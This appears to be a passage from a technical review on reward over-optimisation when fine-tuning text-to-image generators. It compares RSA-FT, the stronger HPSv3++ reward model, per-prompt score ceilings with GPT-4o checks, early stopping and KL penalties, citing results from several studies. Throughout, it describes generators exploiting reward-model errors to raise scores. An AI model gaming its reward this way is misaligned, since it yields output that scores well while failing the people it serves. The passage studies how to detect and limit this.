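Gradient-based tuning can find images whose high scores depend on tiny details. RSA-FT, the method from Kim and Sim that takes gradients from slightly worsened images and weights, tries to make those images unattractive to the optimiser. For the image, it replaces the reward r(x) with the lowest score nearby:

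flattened reward = minimum of r(x + δ), for all changes δ smaller than ρ

Suppose one image scores 0.80, and no tiny change can lower that below 0.75. Another scores 0.95 because of a faint texture, but a tiny change can lower it to 0.50. The ordinary reward favours the second image, while the flattened reward favours the first because its score stays higher under the worst tiny change. Checking every possible change would take too long, so RSA-FT takes one small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. It does the same with the generator's weights.

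When Kim and Sim tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with AlignProp, worsening only the image raised the held-out ImageReward score from 0.032 to 0.453. Worsening only the weights raised it to 0.511, and doing both raised it to 0.528. The gains were much smaller for methods that already worked well. With DRTune, which calculates gradients at only a tenth of the denoising steps, ImageReward rose from 0.842 to 0.903 and PickScore barely changed.

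The AlignProp result may not be entirely due to less exploitation of the reward. The HPSv2 score used in training also rose from about 25 to 32, so RSA-FT may have made a poorly performing optimiser work better. Kim and Sim also ran a preference study with 17 people, which they consider too small to be conclusive.

Here, FID measures how far the tuned images moved from the original generator's. Flattening the reward reduced this distance from 76 to 49 for ReFL but increased it slightly for DRTune, from 89 to 93. Repairing the reward can therefore keep images closer to the original generator's without a distance penalty, but it doesn't do so reliably.

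Flattening also leaves broad biases in place. Images very close to the colour hallway are also in colour, because turning a colour photograph black and white is a large change. These images probably score almost as highly, so comparing the hallway with them doesn't reveal the error.

### Training a stronger reward model

A reward model trained on better data might correct broad biases directly. *HPSv3++* reports a comparison on Qwen-Image in which only the reward model changed. Twelve people compared images for 100 prompts and preferred those from the HPSv3++ run 77.5 per cent of the time. The question they answered combined prompt match and overall quality, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

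Automatic scores give a mixed answer. The table follows two generators through 500 steps of tuning, with CLIP similarity multiplied by 100.

| Generator | Reward | GenEval at start | Best GenEval | GenEval at step 500 | CLIP at start | CLIP at step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | HPSv3 | 0.947 | 0.970 (step 500) | 0.970 | 28.08 | 27.61 |
| Qwen-Image | HPSv3++ | 0.947 | 0.976 (step 300) | 0.968 | 28.08 | 26.09 |
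| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv3 | 0.870 | 0.893 (step 200) | 0.825 | 27.05 | 26.29 |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv3++ | 0.870 | 0.908 (step 400) | 0.903 | 27.05 | 24.59 |

On FLUX, HPSv3++ prevented most of the late drop in GenEval score, which is good evidence that the images kept the requested objects. But CLIP similarity fell further with HPSv3++ on both generators, possibly because the images gained detail or lost something that GenEval's simple prompts don't test.

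The researchers also found that both reward models were more prone to reward hacking under aggressive training settings, and that the visible difference between the two shrank under gentler settings. The better reward model seems to tolerate more optimisation, but only up to a point.

### A ceiling for each prompt

Ba and colleagues offer a different explanation of over-optimisation. They generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the range of scores, including the highest, varied from prompt to prompt. A good picture of a plain grey wall might never score above 0.6, for example, while a palace could reach 0.9. They argue that many methods ignore this and minimise

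loss = C − weighted sum of rewards

where C is one constant for all prompts. If C is higher than any good image of the wall can score, training keeps pushing after the wall is as good as it can be. The only way left to raise the score is to exploit the reward models' errors.

The problem is that the push towards a higher score doesn't weaken as the image approaches its ceiling. The value of C can't be the cause, because C is a constant and disappears from the gradient. Training would go exactly the same way with C = 0.6 or C = 100.

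The gradient of a squared loss, (ceiling − score)², with respect to the score shrinks to zero as the score rises to its ceiling. Its size is twice the remaining gap, so at a score of 0.5 it is 0.2 for the wall, whose ceiling is 0.6, and 0.8 for the palace, whose ceiling is 0.9.

Ba and colleagues estimate the ceilings from 50 images per prompt, generated before training. They use the images on the Pareto frontier as targets, meaning those that no other image can beat on one reward without scoring lower on another. Optimal transport then matches new images to these targets so that the total squared difference in scores is small. The original generator can already reach every target, so the method resembles a proximity limit. But it limits only the scores, not the images themselves, so a flawed image could still reach the same scores.

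The full method has two more parts. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o inspects sample images for damage typical of each reward model. If it finds any, it removes the reward responsible and returns training to an earlier checkpoint. It removed HPS at step 200 and CLIP similarity at step 600. Once only stable rewards remain, training switches to new targets taken from the best images in each batch, so the ceilings can rise.

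| Training | Better on all four rewards | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, best weights | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Weighted sum with a ceiling for each prompt | 13.7% | 3.5% |
| Frontier targets and optimal transport | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| The same, with GPT-4o's checks | 14.9% | 4.3% |
| Full method | 17.1% | 2.4% |

The ceilings helped little by themselves. Frontier targets without the checks did worse than an ordinary weighted sum, and GPT-4o's checks doubled the share of images that improved on every reward. Removing bad rewards and going back to an earlier checkpoint probably explain more of the method's success than the theory about ceilings does.

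Ten annotators judged images for 300 prompts on fidelity and visual appeal together. They preferred the full method to the original generator in 76 per cent of comparisons and to the best weighted sum in 80 per cent, but to training on HP alone in only 61 per cent. The evidence on fidelity alone is unclear, because the full method raised average CLIP similarity from 0.337 to 0.353 but scored higher than the original generator on only 44 per cent of images.

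### Early stopping

Early stopping limits how far the model's weights can move from their starting values, without measuring that distance. If each update can move the weights by at most a certain amount, 500 updates can move them by at most 500 times that amount. Early stopping doesn't require choosing a penalty weight or running a reference model during training. In the language-model experiments by Gao and colleagues, it worked as well as a KL penalty.

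In Apple's *DiT-Air* paper, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025) tuned their generator on HPSv2 with a method similar to DRaFT, using the 2,000 prompts on which the generator had scored lowest. They stopped training early because HPSv2 occasionally gave very high scores to poor images.

The GenEval score rose from 79.0 to 82.9 during this stage, and the score on T2I-CompBench, another test of prompt-following, rose from 55.3 to 59.5. A short run on an imperfect reward can evidently make images follow the prompt more closely. But Chen and colleagues don't report a longer run, so the results don't show how much damage stopping early prevented. Chen and colleagues also don't explain how they chose the stopping point.

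The main difficulty with stopping early is choosing the checkpoint. When *HPSv3++* tuned FLUX on HPSv3, CLIP similarity peaked at step 100 and GenEval at step 200, while HPSv2 and the aesthetic score were still rising at step 500. The choice of checkpoint therefore depends on which measure one trusts. Step counts from other studies don't help much, since the damage became severe at around step 160 in *Pref-GRPO* but only after step 1,200 in Hong and colleagues' HPS run.

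Ba and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the reward scores. In one test, human experts saw damage caused by HPS from step 200, but neither the average scores nor their spread changed clearly at that point. The KL divergence between the scores and a reference distribution jumped, but it did so for all four rewards at once, so it didn't show which one was responsible.

GPT-4o's checks are a more promising way to automate the decision. They agreed with human experts on 90.5 per cent of 200 examples and cost 1.5 cents each. But GPT-4o works from examples of how each reward model has failed before, so it may miss a new kind of failure. It also looks for visible damage, such as blurred texture or stripes, and not for missing content.

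Even a well-chosen stopping point is a compromise between prompts. Suppose two prompts follow the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n sampling, with one peaking at a distance of 1 and the other at 3. Stopping at a distance of 2 achieves 89 per cent of the maximum gain on the second prompt, but by then the gain on the first has fallen back to zero.

### A repaired reward is still a proxy

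Supporters of penalties can reply that each repair to a reward fixes only the errors someone has noticed. ArtifactReward still scored the flawed image higher in 39 of 202 pairs, and a generator trained on it will tend to produce the flaws that ArtifactReward misses. A penalty doesn't depend on a list of known flaws, so it can also limit damage that nobody predicted.

None of these fixes preserves variety either, because even comparing the quality of images in pairs would not reveal that they were all alike. A KL penalty does discourage the generator from making all its images alike.

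But a penalty does little to correct errors that are already common in the original generator's output, such as drawing the hallway in colour. Correcting those errors requires changing the reward.

Separating the effect of repairing the reward from that of adding a penalty would take four training runs, using the original and the repaired reward, each with and without the penalty. The *HPSv3++* experiments used a KL weight of 0.001 for Qwen-Image and none for FLUX, but they don't provide this comparison because the generators and other settings also differed. GARDO combines the two approaches by using disagreement between reward models to decide which images to penalise.

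In the Flow-GRPO experiments by Liu and colleagues, the KL penalty mainly protected what the reward didn't measure. It preserved image quality when the reward checked only objects or lettering, and variety when the reward was PickScore. A more complete reward would therefore make the penalty less necessary, but variety would still need protection.

Hong and colleagues' set-up could be used to test whether a KL penalty still improves realism when a reward already covers realism. This would mean training on HPS with and without ArtifactReward, and with and without the penalty. Comparing the runs at equal HPS scores would keep a slower run from looking safer just because it had optimised less.
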